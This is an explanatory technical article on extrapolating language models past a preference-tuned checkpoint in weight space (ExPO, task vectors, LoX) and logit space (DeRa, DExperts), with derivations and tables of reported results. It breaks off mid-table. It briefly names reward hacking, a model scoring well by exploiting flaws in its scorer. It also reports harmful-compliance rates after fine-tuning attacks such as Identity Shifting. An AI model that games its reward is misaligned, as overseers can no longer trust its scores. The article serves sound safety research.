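# Extrapolating past an aligned checkpoint in weight space and logit space

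## The two checkpoints and the difference between them

A large language model goes through several rounds of training before release, and its developers usually save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each one. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives the change made by the round between them. A family of methods applies more of this change than training did, without training the model further. Some of these methods work on the model's parameters, and some on the scores used to choose its next word. Others compute the change in a small model and add it to a large one.

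The difference between the checkpoints before and after alignment training contains every change the training made, including any the trainers did not intend. If the training, which aims to make a model helpful and safe, moved the model in a good direction, moving it half as far again in the same direction might improve it further. Alignment training is expensive, while adding more of the difference takes little compute. The open question is when adding more of it strengthens the changes the trainers wanted.

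### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, producing a base model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models whose every intermediate checkpoint is public. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then ran two shorter stages on selected data. All of this took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter model. Post-training, which is everything after these stages, took about nine days.

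Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a much smaller set of good answers to instructions. Picking the better of two answers takes people much less effort than writing a good one, so preference tuning uses these choices as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the choices, which is a second network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits the language model directly to the choices without a reward model.

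*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no human judge. The model earns a reward only when an automatic check finds its answer correct, as with a maths problem whose solution is known. The paper also reports scores for a 405-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to everyday instructions against a baseline's, and on the MATH benchmark. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.4 to 49.8 per cent, but MATH accuracy fell from 63.4 to 59.9 per cent. RLVR then raised MATH accuracy to 67.3 per cent and barely changed the AlpacaEval win rate. Doubling the change from the DPO stage should, to a first approximation, give better chat and worse maths.

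The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one open model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. "Starting checkpoint" therefore means the model before the stage being discussed, and "tuned checkpoint" means the model after it. Usually the starting checkpoint is an SFT model and the tuned checkpoint is that model after preference tuning.

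### Weights, logits and softmax

The weights of a model, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them, and for present purposes they form one long list. Given some text, the network uses its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

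The system draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The odds of token a against token b are exp(z_a − z_b), so adding c to z_a multiplies those odds by exp(c).

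With θ₀ and z₀ for the starting checkpoint and θ₁ and z₁ for the tuned one, the two differences are:

Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀ (the weight difference)

Δz = z₁ − z₀ (the logit difference, with both models reading the same context)

The weight difference is a fixed list of numbers, and adding it to a model gives another ordinary model. The logit difference changes at every token, so using it requires running both checkpoints at each step.

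The methods then apply the difference in some amount λ:

θ_λ = θ₀ + λΔθ, or z_λ = z₀ + λΔz

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Tuning leaves one token's logit 1 higher than the other's, which raises its probability to 73 per cent. Applying the logit difference with λ = 2 widens the gap to 2 and raises the probability to 88 per cent, while λ = 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Applying half the difference (λ = 0.5) gives 62 per cent.

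This arithmetic does not hold for weights, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters. Doubling Δθ need not double Δz. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out one exception in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. If tuning changes only a final linear layer, mixing the weights is the same as mixing the outputs.

### The coefficient λ

At λ = 0 the result is the starting checkpoint, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models. Values above 1 extrapolate past the tuned checkpoint, producing a model that training never reached. Negative values move in the opposite direction from the starting checkpoint, away from the tuned model.

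Transfer is a separate operation that adds the difference between one pair of models to a third model. Even at λ = 1, the result is a model that nobody trained. With logits, the third model can be much larger than the pair, provided that all three share a vocabulary. Emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*) and the closely related proxy-tuning both do this. A weight difference can be transferred only between models of the same architecture, because each number in it must be added to a corresponding weight.

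Papers measure the coefficient from different checkpoints, so their values for the same extrapolation can differ by 1. ExPO, the weight-space method in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), measures from the tuned checkpoint, so its α = 0.5 is λ = 1.5. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the logit-space method DeRa, measures from the starting checkpoint. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tries to predict late checkpoints of a training run from early ones, also measures from the starting checkpoint. Given checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 and a target of step 900, its ratio and λ are both 3.

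| Work | Space | Symbol in the paper | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, ExPO | weights | α | λ = 1 + α |
| Liu and colleagues, DeRa | logits | λ | the same |
| Wang and colleagues, RLVR | logits | α | λ = α |
| Wang and colleagues, RLVR | weights | β | λ = β |

The β in the last row is unrelated to the β in the next few paragraphs, which measures how strongly training holds a model to its starting point.

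The two checkpoints can be siblings instead of an earlier and a later stage of training. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) extrapolate along the line through two models trained from the same SFT checkpoint, one with a looser reward and one with a stricter reward. Their α is the same as λ, with 0 at one sibling and 1 at the other. They argue that such a line is meaningful only if the two models share a starting point, differ in one interpretable respect and were otherwise trained identically. If several things differ, nobody can tell which one caused the behaviour outside the trained interval. An ordinary SFT-to-DPO difference does not obviously meet that standard, because preference data reward many things at once.

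### The reward that two checkpoints imply

There is a theoretical reason to think that the difference between two checkpoints measures something. It comes from the objective that RLHF maximises. For prompts x, responses y, a reward r and a starting model π₀, the objective is:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from π₀ can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. The penalty also keeps responses diverse.

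This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, substitute the formula back into the objective, which for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second costs nothing only when π equals π*. In words, the best policy takes the starting model and reweights each response by its exponentiated reward. The size of β matters a great deal here. If one response beats another by a single point of reward, its odds against the other go up by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

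Taking logarithms turns the formula round:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The two models therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking of responses to that prompt. The log of the ratio between a response's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model is called the implicit reward. DPO uses this relationship to train on preferences. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). It then writes both rewards in terms of log ratios, so that Z(x) cancels, and trains the language model to make the observed choices likely.

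For a given context, the logit difference Δz equals the log ratio of the two models' next-token probabilities, up to a constant shared by every token. This log ratio acts as an implicit reward for each token, so multiplying Δz by λ multiplies that reward by λ. Extrapolating in logit space therefore has a definite meaning, whereas extrapolating in weight space relies on approximation or experiment.

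Mitchell and colleagues observe that any tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, whatever method produced it. The idea therefore applies widely, but the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that anyone wanted what it rewards. If judges favoured long answers, the implicit reward will probably favour them too, and a larger λ will strengthen that bias. Some training runs also omit the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 used verifiable rewards and no KL term. One can still compute the log ratio for such a run, but the optimality argument no longer connects it to the reward that the trainers set.

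### Origins in weight averaging and in decoding

Work in both weight space and logit space predates current alignment training. The weight-space methods build on averaging, which Wortsman and colleagues trace back decades in convex optimisation. They interpolated between CLIP, an image classifier, and a copy of it tuned on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on shifted test sets, such as sketches, rose by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, with no loss on ImageNet itself. Their default was λ = 0.5, halfway between the two models, so in that setting applying part of the learned difference often worked better than applying all of it. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues then averaged many models tuned from the same starting point. They suggest this works because such models often lie in a single basin of low error, so the points between them also perform well. This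 gives some support to interpolation but doesn't show how far the basin extends beyond the tuned model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied the same interpolation to language models.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the difference between the two checkpoints' weights a task vector, and added, combined and negated such vectors. In one experiment they tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, after which 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, extrapolating to a point outside the segment between the two checkpoints. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8 per cent in the original model to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of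 the same size had no effect on toxicity, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

Work in logit space began with a similar aim. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tuned one model on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), then added twice their logit difference to the logits of GPT-2 Large. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52 to about 13 per cent, while the output's perplexity, measured with a larger model, rose from 25 to 32. They also tried replacing the expert with the base model, which gives the formula (1 + α)z − αz⁻, where z are the base model's logits and z⁻ the toxic model's. With α = 2, this is extrapolation from the toxic model through the base model at λ = 3. The chance of a toxic continuation still fell to 19 per cent, but perplexity rose from 25 to 52 and the text became more repetitive.

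*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) goes further and ranks tokens by the difference alone, a large model's log-probability minus a small one's. This is the limit as λ grows and the starting model's own scores stop affecting the ranking. Li and colleagues found that this ranking can favour implausible tokens. In one example, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is about 40,000, which put the token ahead of the correct answer. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token.

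The same thing can happen at modest values of λ. For example, if the small model is the start, the large one is the tuned checkpoint, and both give a sensible token a probability of 10 per cent, then by the formula for z_λ the nonsense token "NetMessage" overtakes that token at a λ of about 2.6.

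## Extending the weight difference past a preference-tuned model

Extrapolating in weight space requires no extra computation when the model runs, because adding a weight difference produces an ordinary model. The best-known such method is ExPO (model extrapolation), and several later methods build on it.

### From two checkpoints to a third

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) arrived at ExPO, in a first version of their paper titled *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, by turning model averaging round. Averaging the weights of an SFT model and its preference-tuned successor usually gives a model whose quality lies between the two. They asked whether the tuned model might itself be such an average, of the SFT model and some better model that nobody had trained. If θ₁ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₂ for some γ between 0 and 1, then solving for the unknown model gives:

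θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α = 1/γ − 1

If the tuned model sits two thirds of the way to the better one, α is 0.5 (λ = 1.5). The algebra gives the location of θ₂ but doesn't guarantee that the model there is good.

Building the new model takes a few lines of code. If preference tuning moved a weight from 0.200 to 0.210, extrapolating with α = 0.3 moves it to 0.213. The same α applies to every weight in the network.

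To choose α, Zheng and colleagues built an extrapolated model for each candidate value and had it answer the 1,000 prompts in the development set of UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions with pairs of answers. A reward model scored the answers, and they kept the α with the highest average score. None of the tested models had been trained using this reward model, which lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its scorer.

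The search generates text but computes no gradients, so one 24-gigabyte GPU is enough for a 7B model. ExPO needs no additional training, but the search does add new supervision, because the reward model scores answers from models that training never produced, and those scores determine how far to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues list this dependence on an outside reward model among the method's limitations.

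### The first-order argument

Let Ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ matches human preferences. Near the tuned checkpoint, a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The dot product on the right is the slope of Ω along the line from the SFT model, measured at the tuned checkpoint. If the slope is positive, a small enough step further along the line improves the model. The argument therefore assumes that the step αΔθ is small and that alignment is still rising at λ = 1.

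To support using a small step, Zheng and colleagues measured the weight changes in zephyr-7b, an open model built on Mistral's 7B base model. The norm (overall length) of the change was 0.9882 from pretraining to SFT and 0.0357 from SFT to DPO, so SFT moved the weights about 28 times as far as preference tuning did. In the final version of the paper, they connect such small changes with the view that alignment training adds no new knowledge to a model.

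This is suggestive, but a comparison with another stage of training isn't quite what the approximation needs. What matters is how sharply Ω bends along the line. Keeping the next term of the expansion gives:

gain ≈ αg − ½α²c

where g is the slope at the tuned checkpoint and c is the rate at which that slope falls as α grows. If both are positive, the gain peaks at α = g/c and is gone by α = 2g/c. Halving the length of Δθ halves g and quarters c, so the best α doubles, other things being equal. This fits the experiments below, in which shorter training runs called for larger values of α.

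Zheng and colleagues used interpolation to test whether alignment rises along the line. They mixed the SFT and tuned weights in various proportions and scored the resulting models with the reward model. The mixtures scored between the two endpoints, as expected if alignment improves steadily from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

The test can't show what happens above λ = 1. For example, a score that follows 2λ − λ² passes the test because it rises from 0 at the SFT model to 0.75 halfway and 1 at the tuned model, but it falls back to 0.75 by λ = 1.5. Any positive α would make such a model worse. The curve would have this shape whenever training had already reached the best point on the line, as it is meant to. The slope just before λ = 1 is better evidence than the overall rise. If the score gains almost nothing between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, there is little reason to expect a larger gain by λ = 1.1.

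So the argument also needs a reason to think that training stopped short. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reward signal is noisy, because it reaches the weights only through labels or scores on sampled text, and that the KL penalty holds the model back. The effect of the penalty follows from the RLHF objective. At a maximum of E[r] − β · KL, the slopes of the two terms cancel in every direction, including along Δθ:

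slope of reward = β × slope of KL

KL is normally still growing at the tuned checkpoint. The reward must then be growing there too, so moving further along the line would increase it. But the trainers deliberately stopped short of that extra reward because they didn't trust the reward model so far from the starting checkpoint, and extrapolation overrides that choice. This is an improvement only if they set β too high, and the first-order argument doesn't establish whether they did.

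### Stopping DPO early and extrapolating

If a short training run already moves the weights in the right direction, extrapolation might replace the rest of the run. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a standard public recipe that applies DPO to zephyr-7b-sft, using about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with preference labels from GPT-4. One pass through the pairs in batches of 128 takes 478 steps. They trained models for 10, 20, 40 and 100 per cent of those steps and applied ExPO to each.

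The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers. The SFT model scored 8.7 per cent. The table also gives average reward on the development prompts, including after further training on the development set's preference pairs.

| Share of the 478 steps | Win rate, DPO only (%) | Win rate with ExPO (%) | Reward, DPO only | Reward after training on development pairs | Reward with ExPO |
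|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 |

The main result comes from the 20 per cent run, where a model given about 96 steps of DPO and one extrapolation beat the fully trained model by four points. The best α was 2.5, so about 70 per cent of the model's final distance from the SFT model came from extrapolation rather than training.

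DPO ran on four 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, and stopping at a fifth of the steps removes four fifths of that work. But choosing α required generating and scoring answers to 1,000 prompts for each of four candidate values (1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0).

The four-point margin slightly overstates the short run's advantage, because only the short run used ExPO. With ExPO, full training reaches 20.2 per cent, about one point behind the short run. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a one-point gap is weak evidence of a difference. It is safer to conclude that a fifth of the training plus extrapolation did about as well as all of the training plus extrapolation, which is still a very good result for anyone paying for the GPUs.

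The 40 per cent run is a more awkward problem. It had seen twice as much data as the 20 per cent run and was the better model before extrapolation, but ExPO raised it only to 16.6 per cent, which is below full training without ExPO. Zheng and colleagues suspect that by this point the model had learned shortcuts such as length bias, which then made up part of Δθ. They found the good stopping point by training several models and comparing them, and doing the same in a new project would use up much of the training saved by stopping early.

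ExPO uses the development set and plain DPO does not, but this probably explains little of ExPO's advantage. In the table's four runs, training on the development pairs raised the reward by at most 0.14 and slightly lowered it for the fully trained model, whereas ExPO raised it by between 0.15 and 2.23. ExPO's reward scores are somewhat optimistic because α was chosen using the same reward model and prompts. The AlpacaEval scores don't have this problem, since they come from other prompts and another judge.

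Zheng and colleagues tested whether a higher learning rate could replace extrapolation, in case the short run had taken steps that were too small. They also tried more passes through the same 20 per cent of the data. Both changes raised the trained model's reward, but neither reached the level of the default run with ExPO, and both reduced the gain from applying ExPO afterwards.

The AlpacaEval results call for some caution because GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and a version of GPT-4 also judged the comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation moves a model further towards GPT-4's preferences. People may well agree with GPT-4 on most of these answers, but the experiment did not include human ratings.

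### Twelve public models

Most users will apply ExPO to a finished model. Zheng and colleagues collected twelve open models, from 1.8B to 70B parameters, whose developers had released both the SFT and the preference-tuned weights. This ruled out Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen, whose developers had released only the final versions. Some of the twelve had been trained with iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in several rounds. The win rates below are again length-controlled.

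| Model | Preference tuning | Best α | Win rate before (%) | Win rate with ExPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | DPO | 0.3 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | DPO | 0.1 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| starling-7b-alpha | RLHF | 0.2 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| starling-7b-beta | RLHF | 0.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| snorkel-7b | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| llama3-8b-iter | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
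| internlm2-1.8b | RLHF | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| internlm2-7b | RLHF | 0.5 | 18.3 | 22.7 |
| internlm2-20b | RLHF | 0.5 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | DPO | 0.5 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | DPO | 0.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | DPO | 0.5 | 21.2 | 25.7 |

All twelve models improved, by about two points on average. Several of the gains are small enough to be noise, but luck is unlikely to explain an improvement in all twelve. The result is also the best evidence that the score was still rising at λ = 1, at least for these models, a premise the interpolation test couldn't check. The raw win rates rose about twice as much as the length-controlled ones, which suggests that longer answers account for part of the apparent benefit.

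Seven of the twelve models did best at α = 0.5, the largest value tested. The table doesn't show whether a larger α would have done better or much worse.

Gains are small on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The 2024 version of the paper reported the largest gain, 0.66, for internlm2-7b and featured it in the introduction. That figure relied on an incorrect baseline score, and the corrected gain is 0.08. The largest gain is now 0.37, for llama3-8b-iter, and eight of the twelve gains are below 0.1. Zheng and colleagues revised the paper in April and May 2025, so anyone citing the 0.66 gain is using the old text.

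The later version also covers models trained with seven other preference algorithms. Extrapolation did not help with KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. Under the first-order argument, this failure would be expected if the model were already at or past the best point on its line, although a poor direction would give the same result. ExPO also failed on pairs of models in which neither had started from the other, which is another sign that the direction matters.

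### Tests by other researchers

*Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback* (2024) applied extrapolation to models that answer questions about video, after each of two rounds of iterative DPO, with α from 0.1 to 0.5. After the first round, every value of α improved on the tuned model, and 0.5 did best. After the second round, the gains were smaller and depended on choosing α well. One would expect this pattern if the first round left the model short of the best point and the second brought it closer, because extrapolation would then have less to add.

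Extrapolation can also run along a single stage of supervised training. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, fine-tuned chat models for two epochs (two passes through the data) on small sets of law, maths and logic problems. They then extrapolated from the checkpoint after the first epoch through the checkpoint after the second. Accuracy changed as follows in two of their models:

| Model | Task | After two epochs (%) | Extrapolated (%) |
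|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | law | 64.78 | 65.42 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | maths | 27.28 | 27.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | logic | 57.22 | 58.89 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | law | 64.34 | 64.94 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | maths | 39.48 | 40.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | logic | 52.68 | 53.63 |

These changes are small. The maths test has 659 problems, so Qwen gained about nine correct answers and DeepSeek lost about one. The scores come from automatic checks against known answers, so a judge's preference for long or polished answers cannot explain them. Tao and colleagues justify extrapolation with the same first-order argument, replacing Ω with the loss on the task. They expect the slope to be favourable because a model with little training data is usually undertrained. Combining the extrapolated model with contrastive decoding raised DeepSeek's maths score to 27.81 per cent, slightly above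 where it had started.

The evidence on supervised training is mixed, however. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from a base model through its SFT model made answers worse, and argued that SFT doesn't optimize for human preference. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports that extrapolation does work at this stage. Its method extrapolates two SFT models separately from their shared base model, then merges the results so that the final model doesn't depend on a single direction. The two findings may be compatible, because supervised training improves whatever its examples demonstrate and doesn't necessarily raise scores on tests of something else.

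For some properties, the useful values of λ are below 1. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that alignment left models overconfident and their answers less varied. They eased the problem by interpolating back towards the pre-alignment weights. A single λ has to suit all of a model's properties at once, which is the main reason to look for finer control.

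### Separate coefficients

Preference tuning for several goals can produce several weight differences. *PEO* (2025) starts from one reference model and tunes a separate copy for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. It averages the copies and then adds a further amount of each difference. With two goals, and averaging weights λ₁ and λ₂ that sum to one, the result is:

θ = θ_ref + (λ₁ + φ₁)Δ₁ + (λ₂ + φ₂)Δ₂

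where φ₁ and φ₂ are the extra amounts. ExPO can only move along one line, whereas this formula reaches a whole plane. A developer who wants more harmlessness can raise φ₂ without pushing helpfulness by the same amount. The price is a separate training run for each goal.

The results of extrapolation depend on how the weight differences are combined. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) concerns models that generate dangerous traffic scenarios for testing self-driving software. One model was tuned to prefer realistic scenarios and another to prefer adversarial ones. Extrapolating along the line between the two quickly produced unstable models, while adding multiples of each learned preference vector worked much better. This may be partly because moving beyond the adversarial model on that line subtracts the realistic model's weights, and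 with them some of what made its scenarios plausible.

Zheng and colleagues used one α for the whole network and left separate values for different modules to future work. Separate values may matter, since *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that tuning the bottom layers improved alignment substantially, while tuning the top layers did little. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) offers a way to find the important layers. The method copies internal activations between the base and tuned models, records how much this changes the model's preference for the better answer, and fits a regression that keeps only the layers that best predict the change.

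Finding the coefficients is the hard part. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so trying five values of α for each would require testing about 2 × 10²² models. Any practical method would have to group the layers or compute which way to adjust each coefficient, and the second option is somewhat like training.

### Extrapolating only the largest components

Another refinement splits each weight matrix's change by size. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple, rank-one matrices, ordered from the largest to the smallest. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, extrapolated only the part of the change that lies in the directions of the first few:

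W = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

Here W_base is a weight matrix before alignment, ΔW is the change that alignment made to it, and Proj_k keeps the part of ΔW that lies in its k largest directions. All of ΔW stays in the model, but only this part is amplified.

Their aim differed from ExPO's. They wanted a model to keep refusing harmful requests after later fine-tuning, which often removes this behavior even when the data is harmless. They aligned Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 preference examples and found that restoring the aligned model's safety to within one percentage point required only the six largest components (k = 6), out of roughly 4,000 in a typical matrix. They then extrapolated with α = 1.25, fine-tuned the model on various datasets and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

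| Later fine-tuning | Harmful compliance without LoX (%) | With LoX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11 | 0 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| Identity Shifting (an attack) | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63 | 9 |

The extrapolated model still learned the new tasks about as well as the model without LoX. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, its maths accuracy was 36.5 per cent, against 37.1 per cent for the other.

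Perin and colleagues also extrapolated the full change, a method they describe as similar to ExPO. The low-rank versions gave the best results on all three datasets in this comparison. Extrapolating the full change also made the outputs meaningless at a smaller α, so they did not test it at 1.25. They attribute this to noise in the smallest components. On this account, much of Δθ is noise from training that is harmless at its original size but does damage when multiplied, rather than something the trainers wanted or a bias they failed to notice.

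To see why the larger components help, they measured harmful compliance at weights around the aligned model's. The aligned model was in a narrow safe region, so ordinary fine-tuning could easily make it unsafe. Extrapolation moved it to a wide region where harmful compliance varied little and the same fine-tuning left it safe.

LoX worked less well elsewhere. With only 22,500 alignment examples, it made Llama 2 more vulnerable to the Identity Shifting attack, raising compliance from 69.3 to 81.3 per cent. On Mistral 7B, it barely changed compliance after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which fell from 80 to 77 per cent with the smaller alignment set and from 69 to 66 per cent with the larger. The Mistral model with more alignment data also produced nonsense at larger values of α, so α had to be reduced to 0.5. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) takes the low-rank idea further, using a single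 component to predict reinforcement learning checkpoints.

The SVD sorts changes by size, regardless of whether the trainers wanted them. LoX works well when safety is among the largest things that alignment changed, as it seems to have been in a model trained on a lot of safety data.

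## Extending the logit difference between a model and its own starting point

In theory, extrapolating to λ = 2 in logit space gives the model that training would have produced with half the KL penalty. The first-order argument for extrapolating weights provides no such description of the model at λ = 2.

Liu and colleagues developed DeRa (decoding-time realignment) because the strength of that penalty, β, is hard to choose. Developers usually look for a good value by repeating the whole alignment run with different values of β, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. DeRa approximates the models those runs would produce, using only the checkpoints from before and after a single run.

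### From a weaker penalty to a sum of logits

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Training at strength β gives:

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing β with β/λ multiplies the exponent by λ. Leaving out the normalising constant, and writing ∝ for "proportional to", the new optimum is:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)/β) = π₀(y|x) · [exp(r(x, y)/β)]^λ

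The first equation also says that exp(r/β) equals Z(x) · π₁/π₀, so the two models can stand in for the reward:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [Z(x) · π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^λ ∝ π₀(y|x) · [π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^λ

Z(x) drops out in the last step because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The result contains neither r nor β, so someone who downloads the two checkpoints can halve the penalty without knowing its original value or the reward used in training.

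This formula describes whole responses, and nobody can compute its normalising constant, which is a sum over every possible response. DeRa applies the same formula to one token at a time, where the sum covers only the vocabulary:

p_λ(v) ∝ p₀(v) · [p₁(v)/p₀(v)]^λ = p₀(v)^(1−λ) · p₁(v)^λ

The log of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens. Taking logs therefore gives:

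log p_λ(v) = λz₁(v) + (1 − λ)z₀(v) + constant

Softmax ignores the constant, so the next-token distribution is:

p_λ = softmax(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₀)

This is the rule z₀ + λΔz in another form.

### What the token-by-token version leaves out

The formula for whole responses is exact if the tuned model is the true optimum for the trainers' reward and β. Real training never quite reaches that optimum because it stops after a limited number of steps on limited data. The formula is still exact for the model's implicit reward, which includes any errors that training introduced.

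Sampling one token at a time adds its own error. Suppose a response opens with A or B, and both models give each opening a 50 per cent chance. Tuning changed nothing after A, but after B it raised the chance of a good ending from 50 to 90 per cent. The whole-response formula opens with B 62 per cent of the time at λ = 2 and 90 per cent at λ = 5, because extra reward is available only after B. DeRa leaves B at 50 per cent in both cases because it uses only the two models' probabilities for the opening, which are equal.

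This may seem odd, because a token's log ratio does take account of what comes later. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, derive what it measures for an optimally tuned model:

β log(p₁(v)/p₀(v)) = immediate reward for v + change in the value of what can follow

However, these values depend on β. In the example, the good and bad endings after B balance exactly at the original β, so B is worth no more than A. At half that β, they no longer balance. Retraining would recompute the values, while DeRa multiplies the old ones by λ.

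Work on a simpler problem has reached the same conclusion. Some methods sharpen a single model by raising the probability of each whole response to a power, which resembles sampling at a low temperature but isn't the same. (If the starting model gave every token equal probability, DeRa would be sampling at temperature 1/λ.) *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of the difference. Token-by-token sampling divides by a new normalising constant at every step, and the product of these constants varies between responses. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the missing factor for each token reflects the expected likelihood of its future completions, and it disappears at the last token.

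Correcting the error requires looking ahead to the rest of the response. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) does this for combinations of models by developing many partial responses in parallel and favouring the promising ones. Closer approximations to the whole-response distribution improved task scores when the combination favoured text to which all the models gave high probability. Extrapolation penalises text that is likely under the starting model, so that result may not carry over.

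### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a borderline request and the reply can begin with one of three tokens. Tuning has made the model more likely to decline. The table gives each token's probability before and after tuning, the ratio of the two, and DeRa's probabilities at two larger values of λ.

| Token | Starting | Tuned | Ratio | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
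| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Well | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

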